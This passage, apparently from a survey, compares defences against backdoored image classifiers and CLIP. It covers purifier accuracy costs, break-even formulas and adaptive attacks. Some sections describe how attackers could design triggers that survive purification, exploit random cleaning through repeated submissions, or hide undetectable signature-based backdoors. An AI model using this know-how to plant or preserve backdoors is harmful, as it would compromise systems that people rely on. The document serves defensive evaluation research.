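where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $\tilde x$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and sim is the similarity between a picture and its caption. The first term makes the neurons ignore the trigger, and the second preserves the matches CLIP has already learned. This step takes 64 clean pictures, but the whole method uses 50,000.

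The next table shows clean accuracy and ASR when CLIP sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP, and PAR is the strongest competing defense against it.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21 / 87.73 | 54.13 / 33.67 | 53.57 / 6.03 | 56.12 / 0.02 |
| Blended | 58.74 / 96.35 | 54.64 / 64.10 | 54.18 / 0.16 | 53.50 / 0.14 |
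| SIG | 58.30 / 82.57 | 54.36 / 55.59 | 51.96 / 22.94 | 54.27 / 0.28 |
| WaNet | 58.64 / 96.18 | 54.59 / 58.38 | 53.89 / 4.51 | 54.76 / 0.09 |
| BadCLIP | 58.32 / 98.36 | 54.16 / 86.03 | 50.95 / 17.78 | 55.25 / 0.49 |

With a sixth attack included, InverTune cut average ASR from 90.2% to 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 57.6% to 55.0%. The abstract gives the average reduction in ASR as 97.87 percentage points, but that figure is for BadCLIP alone, and the actual average is 89.88 points.

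InverTune works about equally well for patches, faint overlays and WaNet's warp. A mask and a pattern can't reproduce a warp exactly, but the reconstruction only has to activate the neurons that the real trigger uses. Neural Cleanse identifies the target by looking for an unusually small trigger, which can fail for faint overlays. InverTune identifies the target before reconstructing the trigger, so the trigger's size matters less.

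## What purification costs in clean accuracy

An input purifier lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images. The table gives average CIFAR-10 results for six purifiers, each taken from the paper that introduced the method. "CA lost" is the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | Reported by | Attacks | CA lost | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampDetox | Yang and colleagues | 10 | 2.3 | 84.2 | 3.6 |
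| SemPurify | Yu and colleagues | 5 | 3.1 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| BDFirewall | Li and colleagues | 11 | 4.3 | 82.4 | 2.5 |
| Lite-BD | *Lite-BD* | 10 | 5.1 | 82.1 | 7.2 |
| ZIP | Shi and colleagues | 3 | 5.4 | 72.5 | 5.9 |
| TRIM | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 5 | 6.1 | not reported | 3.8 |

The attacks succeed almost every time without a defence, which leaves room for all six purifiers to lower the attack success rate (ASR) by 93 to 99 points. For each point of ASR removed, clean accuracy falls by between 0.025 points (SampDetox) and 0.064 points (TRIM).

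These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the teams used different attacks and trained their own backdoored classifiers, and the ZIP team adjusted its settings to the attack. The meaning of PA also varies slightly between rows. The tests of ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify include pictures that already belong to the attacker's class, while Li and colleagues evidently leave them out, since their undefended PA can be zero. At a PA of 85%, this changes the result by less than two points. For the LIRA attack on traffic signs, Lite-BD has a PA of 80.4% and an ASR of 51.5%. These add up to 132%, which is impossible for a single set of pictures unless almost a third of them already belong to the attacker's class.

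### ZIP and SampDetox in other teams' tests

Researchers often use ZIP and SampDetox as baselines, so each purifier's results can be compared across studies. The next table covers only the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and lists the clean accuracy (CA) lost, followed by the attack success rate (ASR).

| Test by | Network | Patch, in pixels | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 2×2 | 5.9 / 0.90 | 10.9 / 1.04 |
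| Yang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 3×3 | 3.9 / 7.17 | 2.4 / 2.11 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | ResNet-50 | 3×3 | 12.5 / 5.56 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 3×3 | 16.6 / 81.10 | 4.8 / 14.12 |
| *Lite-BD* | ResNet-18 | 6×6 | 6.4 / 100 | 18.7 / 98.8 |

ZIP and SampDetox both range from almost perfect protection to almost none. Their loss of clean accuracy also varies, and a larger loss does not mean more protection. ZIP lost the most clean accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, where it let four fifths of the attacks through. SampDetox lost less than ZIP in two of the tests and more in the other two.

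### Which causes the papers can separate

Patch size may well explain these differences, since the smallest patch gave the lowest ASRs and the largest gave the highest. A 2×2 patch covers 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, and a 6×6 patch covers 3.5%. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox may rebuild their larger patch. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy increased the patch size from 3×3 to 7×7, ASR after ZIP rose from 5.56% to 39.12% for BadNets and from 23.66% to 71.12% for a physical patch attack. For LC, it fell slightly, from 88.20% to 81.56%.

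Those tests differed in more than patch size, however. The undefended BadNets model had a CA of 91.29% with the small patch but 82.31% with the large one. TRIM appears to raise the second figure to 87.20%, which is hard to explain for a method that is supposed to leave most clean images unchanged.

Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.17% for ZIP, while Li and colleagues measured 81.10%. Both teams used a 3×3 patch and the same dataset and architecture, so patch size can't explain this gap either. Their separately trained classifiers may have reacted differently to what was left of the patch, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. ZIP's loss of clean accuracy also differed by almost 13 points between the two sets of models, while SampDetox's differed by only about two. The teams probably ran ZIP with different settings or diffusion models.

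Both teams ran SampDetox with the same diffusion model and step counts, so the trained classifier is the most likely explanation for their different results. An unlucky choice of classifier could greatly weaken the defense, since TrojanNN's attack success rate after SampDetox was 1.86% in one test and 72.95% in the other.

The choice of network seems to matter less. In Li and colleagues' tests, BDFirewall lowered CA over seven attacks by an average of 2.4 points on a vision transformer, 3.1 on MobileNetV2, 4.1 on PreActResNet-18 and 5.5 on PreActResNet-34. BadNets' ASR stayed between 0.7% and 2.4% across these networks. With Lite-BD it varied more, from 0.3% on DenseNet-121 to 17.5% on a vision transformer. Both ranges are much smaller than the gap of 80 points or more between ZIP's results.

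The effect of resolution is harder to judge. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 224 pixels across before testing, but they don't make clear whether they added the 3×3 patch before or after enlarging. If they added it before, it became about 21 pixels wide, and a blur over small blocks would hardly change its interior. If they added it after, it covered only 0.02% of the picture. The disagreement about ZIP also appears with the larger photographs of Imagenette, so low resolution isn't the reason for it. On Imagenette, Yu and colleagues measured a BadNets ASR of 2.80% and a CA loss of 1.9 points, while Li and colleagues measured 80.09% and 18.2 points.

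The choice of diffusion model clearly affects clean accuracy. On traffic signs, SampDetox reduced clean accuracy by 46.1 points on average in Yu and colleagues' tests, where no purifier had clean data from the task. It reduced it by 5.8 points in *Lite-BD*, whose baselines used diffusion models trained on the test datasets. Those tests also differed in many other ways, but Yang and colleagues' experiment with celebrity faces, which changed only the diffusion model, suggests the same effect.

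Researchers can therefore separate the effects of the purifier's settings from those of its diffusion model fairly well, because they can change either one and keep the same backdoored classifier. Changing the patch size or the network requires training a new classifier, so random variation in training also affects the result. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated their tests of TRIM with five random seeds and found a standard deviation in ASR of less than one point, but they don't specify whether they trained a new classifier for each seed. A better comparison would test every purifier on the same downloadable backdoored models, with several models for each attack.

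### When a purifier pays for itself

A four-point loss of clean accuracy may matter more than it appears to beside a fall of more than 90 points in ASR, because ASR measures only triggered inputs, which are probably far rarer than the ordinary inputs affected by the accuracy loss.

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 pictures, of which 10 carry a BadNets trigger. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, BDFirewall lowered CA from 91.33% to 87.13% and ASR from 95.03% to 2.38%. At those rates, the user gets these results:

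| | Without BDFirewall | With BDFirewall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,990 ordinary pictures | 866 | 1,286 | 420 more |
| Successful attacks among 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 9.3 fewer |

BDFirewall causes about 45 extra errors for every attack it stops, so it is worth using here only if a successful attack does at least 45 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

For the general case, let $q$ be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, $C$ the loss of clean accuracy and $A$ the fall in ASR, all as fractions. Let $k$ be the cost of a successful attack, measured in ordinary errors. The purifier pays if $qAk$ is greater than $(1-q)C$, or

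$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{C}{A}.$$

With $q = 0.001$, $C = 0.0420$ and $A = 0.9265$, the right-hand side is $999 \times 0.0453 \approx 45$. It falls to 4.5 if one input in a hundred carries a trigger and rises to 453 if one in ten thousand does. The differences between purifiers matter much less. At one trigger per thousand inputs, the averages in the first table give break-even values from 25 for SampDetox to 64 for TRIM.

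A badly matched purifier can lower CA much more. When Li and colleagues trained BDFirewall's networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, the loss of CA for BadNets grew to 10.8 points and the break-even value to 116. ZIP's break-even value varies even more between tests. At the same trigger rate, it is 42 based on Yang and colleagues' BadNets figures and about 1,190 based on Li and colleagues'. In *Lite-BD*, ZIP stopped no BadNets attacks, so no value of $k$ would justify using it.

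The formula treats an attack as harmless once the attacker's label is gone, although the picture may still get another wrong label. Let $E$ be the increase in such errors among triggered inputs. The condition then becomes

$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{C}{A} + \frac{E}{A}.$$

For BDFirewall and BadNets, $E$ is 0.126, which adds only 0.14 to the break-even value of 45. When triggers are rare, clean accuracy therefore affects the total cost far more than PA does. PA matters more when triggers are common or when the attacker's label is no worse than any other mistake. If a photo album files a dog under "cat", for example, it makes little difference who caused the error. With $k = 1$, BDFirewall would reduce the total number of errors only if about one picture in twenty carried a trigger. For a lock that opens when it recognises a face, $k$ could easily be in the thousands.

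Users rarely know $q$, and it should include the chance that the model has no backdoor at all. If one supplier in twenty sells a backdoored model, and one input in a thousand to such a model carries a trigger, the overall rate is one in 20,000. BDFirewall's break-even value would then be about 900, assuming that it reduces accuracy as much for a model without a backdoor as for a backdoored one. The main comparisons in the SampDetox and SemPurify papers don't test that assumption, because they list the accuracy of a model without a backdoor only when no defence is in place.

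### Cleaning every input or only the suspicious ones

A user could avoid most of the cost by cleaning only the inputs that a detector flags. Suppose that it flags a share $h$ of the triggered inputs and a share $f$ of the clean ones, and that cleaning harms the flagged clean inputs as often as any others. The break-even condition is then

$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{f\,C}{h\,A}.$$

Suppose a detector finds 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. With BDFirewall as the purifier and the same 10,000 pictures, the user would have 21 extra errors instead of 420 and stop 8.3 attacks instead of 9.3. The break-even value would drop from 45 to 2.5.

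Whether to clean the remaining pictures as well is a separate decision. Doing so would stop about 0.9 more attacks and cause about 399 more errors, which is worthwhile only if

$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{(1-f)\,C}{(1-h)\,A} \approx 430.$$

If an attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, selective cleaning is the best option, followed by cleaning everything and then doing nothing. If the detector finds only half of the triggers, the threshold above which cleaning everything is better than selective cleaning falls to 86 errors, so cleaning everything becomes the better choice.

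#### False alarms that always do harm

This calculation underestimates the clean accuracy lost with TRIM and Lite-BD, because their false alarms occur only when an alteration has changed the model's answer, usually from right to wrong.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report both the false-alarm rate and the clean accuracy for four less common kinds of trigger:

| Attack | Clean pictures flagged (%) | CA lost (points) |
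|---|---|---|
| Two triggers | 5.16 | 5.60 |
| Distributed | 2.92 | 1.89 |
| Input-aware | 5.06 | 4.53 |
| VSSC | 6.19 | 5.44 |

On average, CA falls by about nine tenths of the false-alarm rate. Replacing $fC$ with $f$ in the formula is therefore more realistic for a detector of this type. The example detector's break-even value would then be about 60, higher than the 45 for cleaning every picture with BDFirewall. This helps explain why TRIM, which repaints only suspicious regions, loses the most CA in the first table.

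The damage is also easy to overlook because few cleaned pictures have visible artefacts. Near TRIM's default size limit, about 3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures had them after cleaning, but CA fell by 6.1 points in the main comparison. On ImageNet-10, 1.0% to 1.6% of clean pictures had them, and CA fell by 4.8 points.

#### Missed triggers

Yu and colleagues tested both approaches on the same backdoored models. SemPurify cleans every picture, while DataElixir leaves unflagged pictures unchanged. The table shows the gains and losses from choosing SemPurify over DataElixir, again with 10 triggers in 10,000 pictures and averaged over five attacks.

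| Dataset | Extra ordinary errors | Extra attacks stopped | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 228 | 0.01 | about 17,500 |
| GTSRB | 402 | 1.1 | 356 |
| Imagenette | 254 | 3.1 | 81 |

On CIFAR-10, DataElixir stops almost as many attacks as SemPurify, which cleans everything. However, SemPurify's PA, the share of triggered images classified correctly, is about 16 points higher. On Imagenette, DataElixir does not reduce clean accuracy on average, but it lets more than a third of the attacks through.

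These averages don't show the main risk of selective cleaning, which is that a detector may catch one kind of trigger nearly every time and miss another completely, letting it reach the model at full strength. A user with a single backdoored model faces one of those cases, not the average. For Blended noise on Imagenette, DataElixir lowered ASR only from 99.77% to 96.66%, while SemPurify lowered it to 0.28%. SemPurify would cause 184 more ordinary errors and stop 9.6 more attacks, so it would be the better choice if an attack did more harm than 19 ordinary errors. But to choose on this basis, the user would have to know which trigger to expect, which is usually impossible with black-box access.

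## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Nearly all the attack success rates (ASRs) so far come from attackers who knew nothing about the purifier. A real attacker can read the papers that describe it and often download its code. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the purifier works and chooses the trigger, or trains the model, so that the attack still succeeds after cleaning.

### What makes a test adaptive

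Let $g$ be the purifier, $f$ the backdoored model and $r$ the function that adds the trigger. An ordinary test takes a list of known attacks and reports the ASR for each. An adaptive test looks for the worst case in the whole set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks that the attacker could carry out:

$$\max_{(f,\,r)\in\mathcal{A}} \Pr\big[f(g(r(x))) = y_t\big].$$

Every model in the set must still classify clean images well enough to pass the buyer's checks. Nobody can search the whole set, so even an adaptive test shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack found. A search aimed at $g$ should still get much closer to the worst case than a list of attacks compiled without $g$ in mind.

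Testing a defence on more standard attacks doesn't show whether it withstands an attacker who knows about it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on CIFAR-10 against attackers with three different goals: one fixed label, a different wrong label for each class, and any wrong label at all. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 4.71%, 4.56% and 4.04%, respectively. Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a nearly invisible trigger for the image encoder CLIP. ASR fell from 98.30% to 0.20% on a set of object photographs and from 99.30% to 3.20% on photographs of pets. Both results show that the defences work on a wide range of attacks, but BadCLIP optimises its trigger to fool CLIP, not to survive SemPurify.

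In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi call LIRA "adaptive", which is confusing here because LIRA learns its trigger together with the model but takes no account of Lite-BD in training. Its low ASR on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show how well Lite-BD withstands an attacker who knows the defence.

A useful adaptive test also specifies what the attacker knows and controls. The attacker may know only the general method, or also the settings, or even the purifier's exact weights. Yang and colleagues have published SampDetox's code and recommended step counts, so an attacker can reproduce it closely. BDFirewall's users train several of its networks themselves, so an attacker would know the training procedure but not the resulting weights. Li and colleagues let the attacker run the entire training process, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assume an attacker who only poisons the training data. The second attacker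 can still choose a trigger with TRIM in mind, but can't adjust the training to suit that trigger.

### A trigger only has to leave a trace

A backdoor still works if cleaning leaves a consistent trace of the trigger that the attacker has trained the model to recognise.

Conflicting results between research teams suggest that such traces are common. Light noise and denoising stopped most BadNets attacks on Yang and colleagues' classifier but almost none on Li and colleagues', probably because the teams had trained their classifiers separately. An attacker could deliberately make a classifier sensitive to what the purifier leaves behind, which neither team was trying to do.

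An attacker might not need a new training method. Suppose one ordinary training run in ten produces a model that still responds to the trigger after cleaning. An attacker who trained 20 models would have an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of getting at least one such model. A researcher who trained only one model for each attack would miss the problem nine times out of ten.

A rough calculation shows how much of a trigger noise can leave behind. Take a pattern that raises or lowers each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 4 levels out of 255. SampDetox's strongest noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels, so the pattern is invisible in any single value. Added up over all the values, though, the pattern shifts the total evidence by

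$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{4}{25}\approx 9$$

standard deviations. A detector that knew both the pattern and the clean image could tell the noisy triggered image from the noisy clean one with fewer than one error in 100,000.

This is an upper limit on what an attacker could exploit, because a real classifier doesn't have access to the clean image and denoising may discard the pattern. It still shows that the noise alone doesn't erase the trigger. Much of the protection comes from the denoiser and from the fact that the classifier never learned to detect faint patterns in noisy images.

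### What the six papers report

In Shi and colleagues' main experiments on ZIP, the closest thing to an adaptive test was PhysicalBA, an attack whose patch is prepared for image transformations in general but not specifically for ZIP's blur and diffusion model. Shi and colleagues also chose ZIP's settings to suit each attack, which favoured the defender. In an adaptive test, the defender would fix the settings first and the attacker would respond to them.

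Yang and colleagues write that they tested SampDetox against "SOTA [state-of-the-art] adaptive attacks" and present the results in an appendix. The wording suggests that other researchers had already published these attacks, which would make them a weaker test than a trigger trained against SampDetox itself. An informed attacker might use a trigger that the diffusion model can generate, as the CBA attack does.

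Li and colleagues report no adaptive test of BDFirewall in the main paper or the appendices. The closest is their experiment with replacement patches and overlays, but they didn't choose any of these to defeat BDFirewall. The experiment also leaves out low-visibility triggers because, they explain, these are complex transformations specific to each image and can't simply be swapped for another pattern. This leaves the third stage untested against any variation on its four standard attacks.

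*Lite-BD* doesn't include an adaptive test either. Miah and Bi mention newer attacks that hide a trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image, but they don't test against them. These attacks would be a natural test because Lite-BD's two stages deal with pixels and frequencies separately.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't test TRIM against an attacker who knows it. Their experiment with two triggers comes close, because they ran it to examine a weakness they had identified. They warn that the low attack success rate in that experiment doesn't guarantee a low rate for other combinations of triggers.

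The main SemPurify paper doesn't test attacks adapted to the defence. Its hardest trigger is a faint cartoon, whose recognisable content the restoration might preserve. Yu and colleagues took the cartoon from an existing attack and didn't adjust it to SemPurify's tagging model or image generator.

### Tests that would probe the designs

Each purifier depends on an assumption about triggers that an attacker could try to violate. The table lists one such assumption for each method and a way to test it.

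| Purifier | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | Blur and loose steering remove the trigger | Fix both settings, then let the attacker choose the trigger |
| SampDetox | Triggers that resist noise are easy to see | Search for a trigger that is both robust and faint |
| BDFirewall | Each trigger suits one of the three stages | Vary size and opacity continuously |
| Lite-BD | Rescaling or removing one band breaks the trigger | Use a trigger spread over several broad bands |
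| TRIM | Repainting one region changes the label | Use two triggers that each work alone |
| SemPurify | The tags and embeddings carry no trigger | Choose a trigger that alters the embeddings |

#### Triggers between the classes

SampDetox's premise is based on ten attacks whose designers were not trying to make a trigger both faint and robust. The near absence of such triggers among these attacks may therefore reflect the designers' aims more than the limits of what is possible.

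Some triggers fall between BDFirewall's classes, such as the half-transparent logo. A full-size pattern at 60% opacity does too, because the second stage trains only on overlays of up to 40%. A systematic test could use ten opacity levels and five sizes, then report the worst of the 50 results. This would take more work than Li and colleagues' main experiment on CIFAR-10, because each combination needs its own backdoored classifier.

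#### Several triggers at once

In their study of visibility, Yang and colleagues assume each image contains only one kind of trigger, and BDFirewall's experiments have the same restriction. A test could put a patch on top of a faint overlay and train the model to respond to either, so that BDFirewall would have to remove both.

TRIM could handle two independent triggers by repainting regions in pairs, but this becomes slow when an image has many regions. Its CIFAR-10 images have about four regions, which make only six pairs, while an ImageNet-10 image has around 50, which make 1,225. With the quick repainting method and a ResNet-50 classifier, each trial takes about 0.06 seconds, so testing all the pairs would take over a minute per image. Three independent triggers would require testing 19,600 combinations, which would take about 20 minutes.

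TRIM's memory needs a separate test. TRIM reuses earlier verdicts on similar regions, so an attacker who can submit images may be able to influence how it treats later images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured how much time the memory saves, but they didn't test TRIM against an attacker who tries to fill the memory with wrong verdicts.

#### Purifiers with compromised parts

All six purifiers can use networks that someone else has trained:

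| Purifier | Pretrained parts in the experiments |
|---|---|
| ZIP | OpenAI's diffusion model |
| SampDetox | A diffusion model |
| BDFirewall | SampDetox's diffusion model, for CIFAR-10 |
| Lite-BD | Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR, which enlarge images |
| TRIM | Segment Anything, an image encoder and, for large images, Stable Diffusion |
| SemPurify | A tagging model, a text-to-image generator and a restoration network |

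A user who doesn't trust the classifier's supplier therefore has to trust the suppliers of these parts. Yu and colleagues state that they assume the tagging model is trustworthy. Yang and colleagues assume that the diffusion model's training data contained no knowledge of the triggers.

Networks that restore images can have backdoors of their own, as the image-enlarging model did in Yu and colleagues' tests. Lite-BD sends every image through a network of the same general kind. If that network had a backdoor, it could add a trigger to the image instead of removing one. A test could replace one part of each purifier with a version known to be compromised and measure how much protection remains.

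### Attacks through a diffusion purifier

Researchers who study adversarial examples, small input changes that fool an ordinary classifier, have more experience with informed attackers. They routinely attack the purifier and the classifier as one system, calculating how a change to the input affects the final label and adjusting the input accordingly. This calculation is difficult when the purifier is a diffusion model, because the model has many steps and adds fresh noise at each one.

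A poorly calculated attack can make a purifier look stronger than it is. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether the usual attacks were suitable for testing diffusion purifiers, since many had been designed for a different kind of defence, and proposed new testing guidelines. A low ASR in an adaptive test is therefore convincing only if the attack was strong enough to succeed against a weak purifier.

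In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to test a purifier for CLIP. The purifier cleans the embedding that CLIP produces for an image, rather than the pixels. One version moves the embedding towards that of the phrase "a photo of a." On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per colour value, accuracy under attack was 91.1%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier defence. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, it was 72.6%, compared with 59.6%.

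These figures don't apply to backdoors. The attacker in those tests could change the input but not CLIP. A backdoor attacker can also train the model, and could make it respond to whatever the purifier leaves in the embedding.

One of Zhang and colleagues' findings does bear on backdoors. They compared 512 clean ImageNet pictures with attacked versions and found that a strong diffusion model, working on pixels, considered both about equally likely. A purifier that moves images towards what the diffusion model considers likely may then have little reason to remove the change. Their theory expresses this as a lower limit on the purifier's risk, which measures how far purification is from reversing the attack:

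$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2\,\sigma^2\Delta t\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{clean}}).$$

The first term is large if the likelihood changes sharply around the attacked images. In that term, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random noise and $\Delta t$ is a short time interval. The second term measures how much the attacked images, as a group, differ from clean ones. If an attacker makes triggered images look more natural, the second term shrinks and the limit rises. A large second term doesn't prove that a purifier is safe, because it can push the limit below zero, and a negative limit gives no information.

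### Backdoor defences that faced an informed attacker

Many detectors that examine a model's internal features relied on triggered and clean images forming separate groups there. This is the clearest example of an assumption that attackers can break. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that poison the training data so that the groups overlap. The attacks made detectors that depended on the separation much less reliable, even though the attacker controlled only the data and not the training process.

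Separation appeared in so many attacks because their designers had no reason to avoid it, and it is not a property of backdoors in general. SampDetox's link between visibility and robustness could also hold only for attacks whose designers had no reason to break it.

*TED-LaST* (2025) is a response to attacks of this kind. It builds on TED, a detector that follows an input through the layers of the network and checks which training examples its features are closest to. A triggered image of a frog may be closest to other frogs in the early layers and to trucks in the later ones. Adaptive attacks can make this path look more normal, so TED-LaST follows the path separately for each label and gives more weight to the layers where triggered inputs stand out. *TED-LaST* reports that the method detects Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and a stronger attack introduced in the same paper. The method needs access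 to the model's internal features, so a customer with only black-box access can't use it.

A defence's designers can miss an important weakness even when they run adaptive tests. Xu and colleagues included adaptive tests in their 2024 paper on BTI-DBF, but Min and colleagues later restored the backdoor with a few triggered images. Designers tend to test the weaknesses they have already thought of, which is a good reason to let others design the attack.

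Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REFINE* that an input purifier has to change an image a lot to break every trigger, but very little if the model is to recognise it. REFINE avoids this conflict by also changing which label each model output stands for. A U-Net transforms the image heavily, and a fixed table translates the model's output into the final label. For example, the U-Net may turn a frog into something the model calls "ship", and the table then translates "ship" back to "frog". The defender trains the U-Net on clean images with the model's weights frozen.

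Chen, Shao and colleagues report that REFINE resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. Yu and colleagues left REFINE out of their comparison with SemPurify because it needs clean data, which they consider unrealistic for a black-box user.

### Randomness and secret settings

Randomness in a purifier helps only if no single trigger works for most of the random choices. Lite-BD shrinks the image by a random factor, and the diffusion purifiers add random noise. Defenders often argue that an attacker can't prepare for a purifier that behaves differently each time, but the attacker can look for a trigger that works in most cases by averaging over many simulated runs.

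Random cleaning can also give the attacker more chances. Suppose a triggered image has a 5% chance of getting through each time, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who can submit it 20 times has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. This would matter for a face-recognition lock.

The defender could clean each image five times and accept a label only if at least three of the results agree. The attacker's chance of success would then fall to about 0.12% per attempt and 2.3% over 20 attempts. This takes five times as much computing time and five queries to the model for each image. Voting also weakens the defence if a trigger gets through more than half the time, because the majority would then usually be wrong.

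A defender could also keep BDFirewall's weights secret, so that an attacker can't calculate exactly how it will change an image. But the attacker can still train a copy using the published method. Training BDFirewall's networks on CIFAR-100 hardly changed its average ASR, so copies trained on different data seem to have similar strengths and may have similar weaknesses. Researchers could test this directly by developing a trigger against one copy and measuring its ASR on another.

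REFINE's translation table could also be kept secret. Even if a trigger made the model answer "cat" every time, the attacker wouldn't know which label the table assigns to "cat". But an attacker with a single target needs to guess only one entry, so with ten classes a blind guess is right one time in ten, even though more than 3.6 million tables are possible. Secrecy gives no protection against an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong label.

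### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their two main constructions have different conditions.

The first works for any classifier but assumes that the defender has only black-box access. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the attacker slightly changes an input so that it encodes a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. On all other inputs it behaves like the original model. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm limited to querying the models can find even one input on which they differ.

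This rules out checking such a model by sending it test inputs before use, but it doesn't rule out purification, because a purifier receives the triggered input from the attacker and doesn't have to find it. A signature hidden in fine detail might be easy to break, since small changes to the signed part make it invalid. An attacker could try to encode the signature in a form that survives cleaning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is possible for a given purifier.

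The second construction remains hidden even from a defender who sees the weights and training data. It applies to two kinds of model, both much simpler than the image classifiers in this field. One uses random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that a version of the learning with errors problem is hard to solve, and the proof for the network assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis. Neither proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in an ordinary ResNet.

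The same paper considers a defence similar to SampDetox's first stage, in which the user adds random noise to the input before classifying it. This can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input and adds somewhat more noise than that. But an attacker who already knows the noise level can choose a larger or differently shaped change. In the extreme case, the user would need so much noise that the classifier would become useless on clean inputs too. SampDetox and BDFirewall both use a published setting of 20 steps, so an attacker can design a trigger with that setting in mind.

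### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain tasks, a backdoor can be removed even if nobody can detect it. Their methods need only black-box access to the model, and they rely on the rule that connects inputs to correct labels, which the attacker can't change.

The idea is easiest to see for a linear rule $h$ on a finite set of inputs, where adding a random input $r$ to any $x$ gives another completely random input. Because the rule is linear,

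$$h(x) = h(x+r) - h(r).$$

The user picks a random $r$, asks the model for the answers to $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second from the first, so the model never receives $x$. Each query looks completely random by itself, so a trigger in $x$ can't influence the result. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating the process three times with new random inputs and taking the majority lowers this bound to about 0.12%.

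Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this approach to real numbers and to rules that are close to linear or polynomial. They call it local mitigation because it corrects the answer for one input at a time. They also describe global mitigation, which replaces the whole model with one free of backdoors. This requires the correct labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which a few strong waves can largely describe.

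Both methods also require the supplied model to be accurate on most inputs, which a buyer can check with clean data. The condition on the task is much harder to meet. Adding a random image to a photograph of a frog produces a picture with no meaningful label, and no known formula recovers "frog" from the model's outputs on such pictures. Image purifiers have to keep the frog recognisable, so the trigger may survive too.
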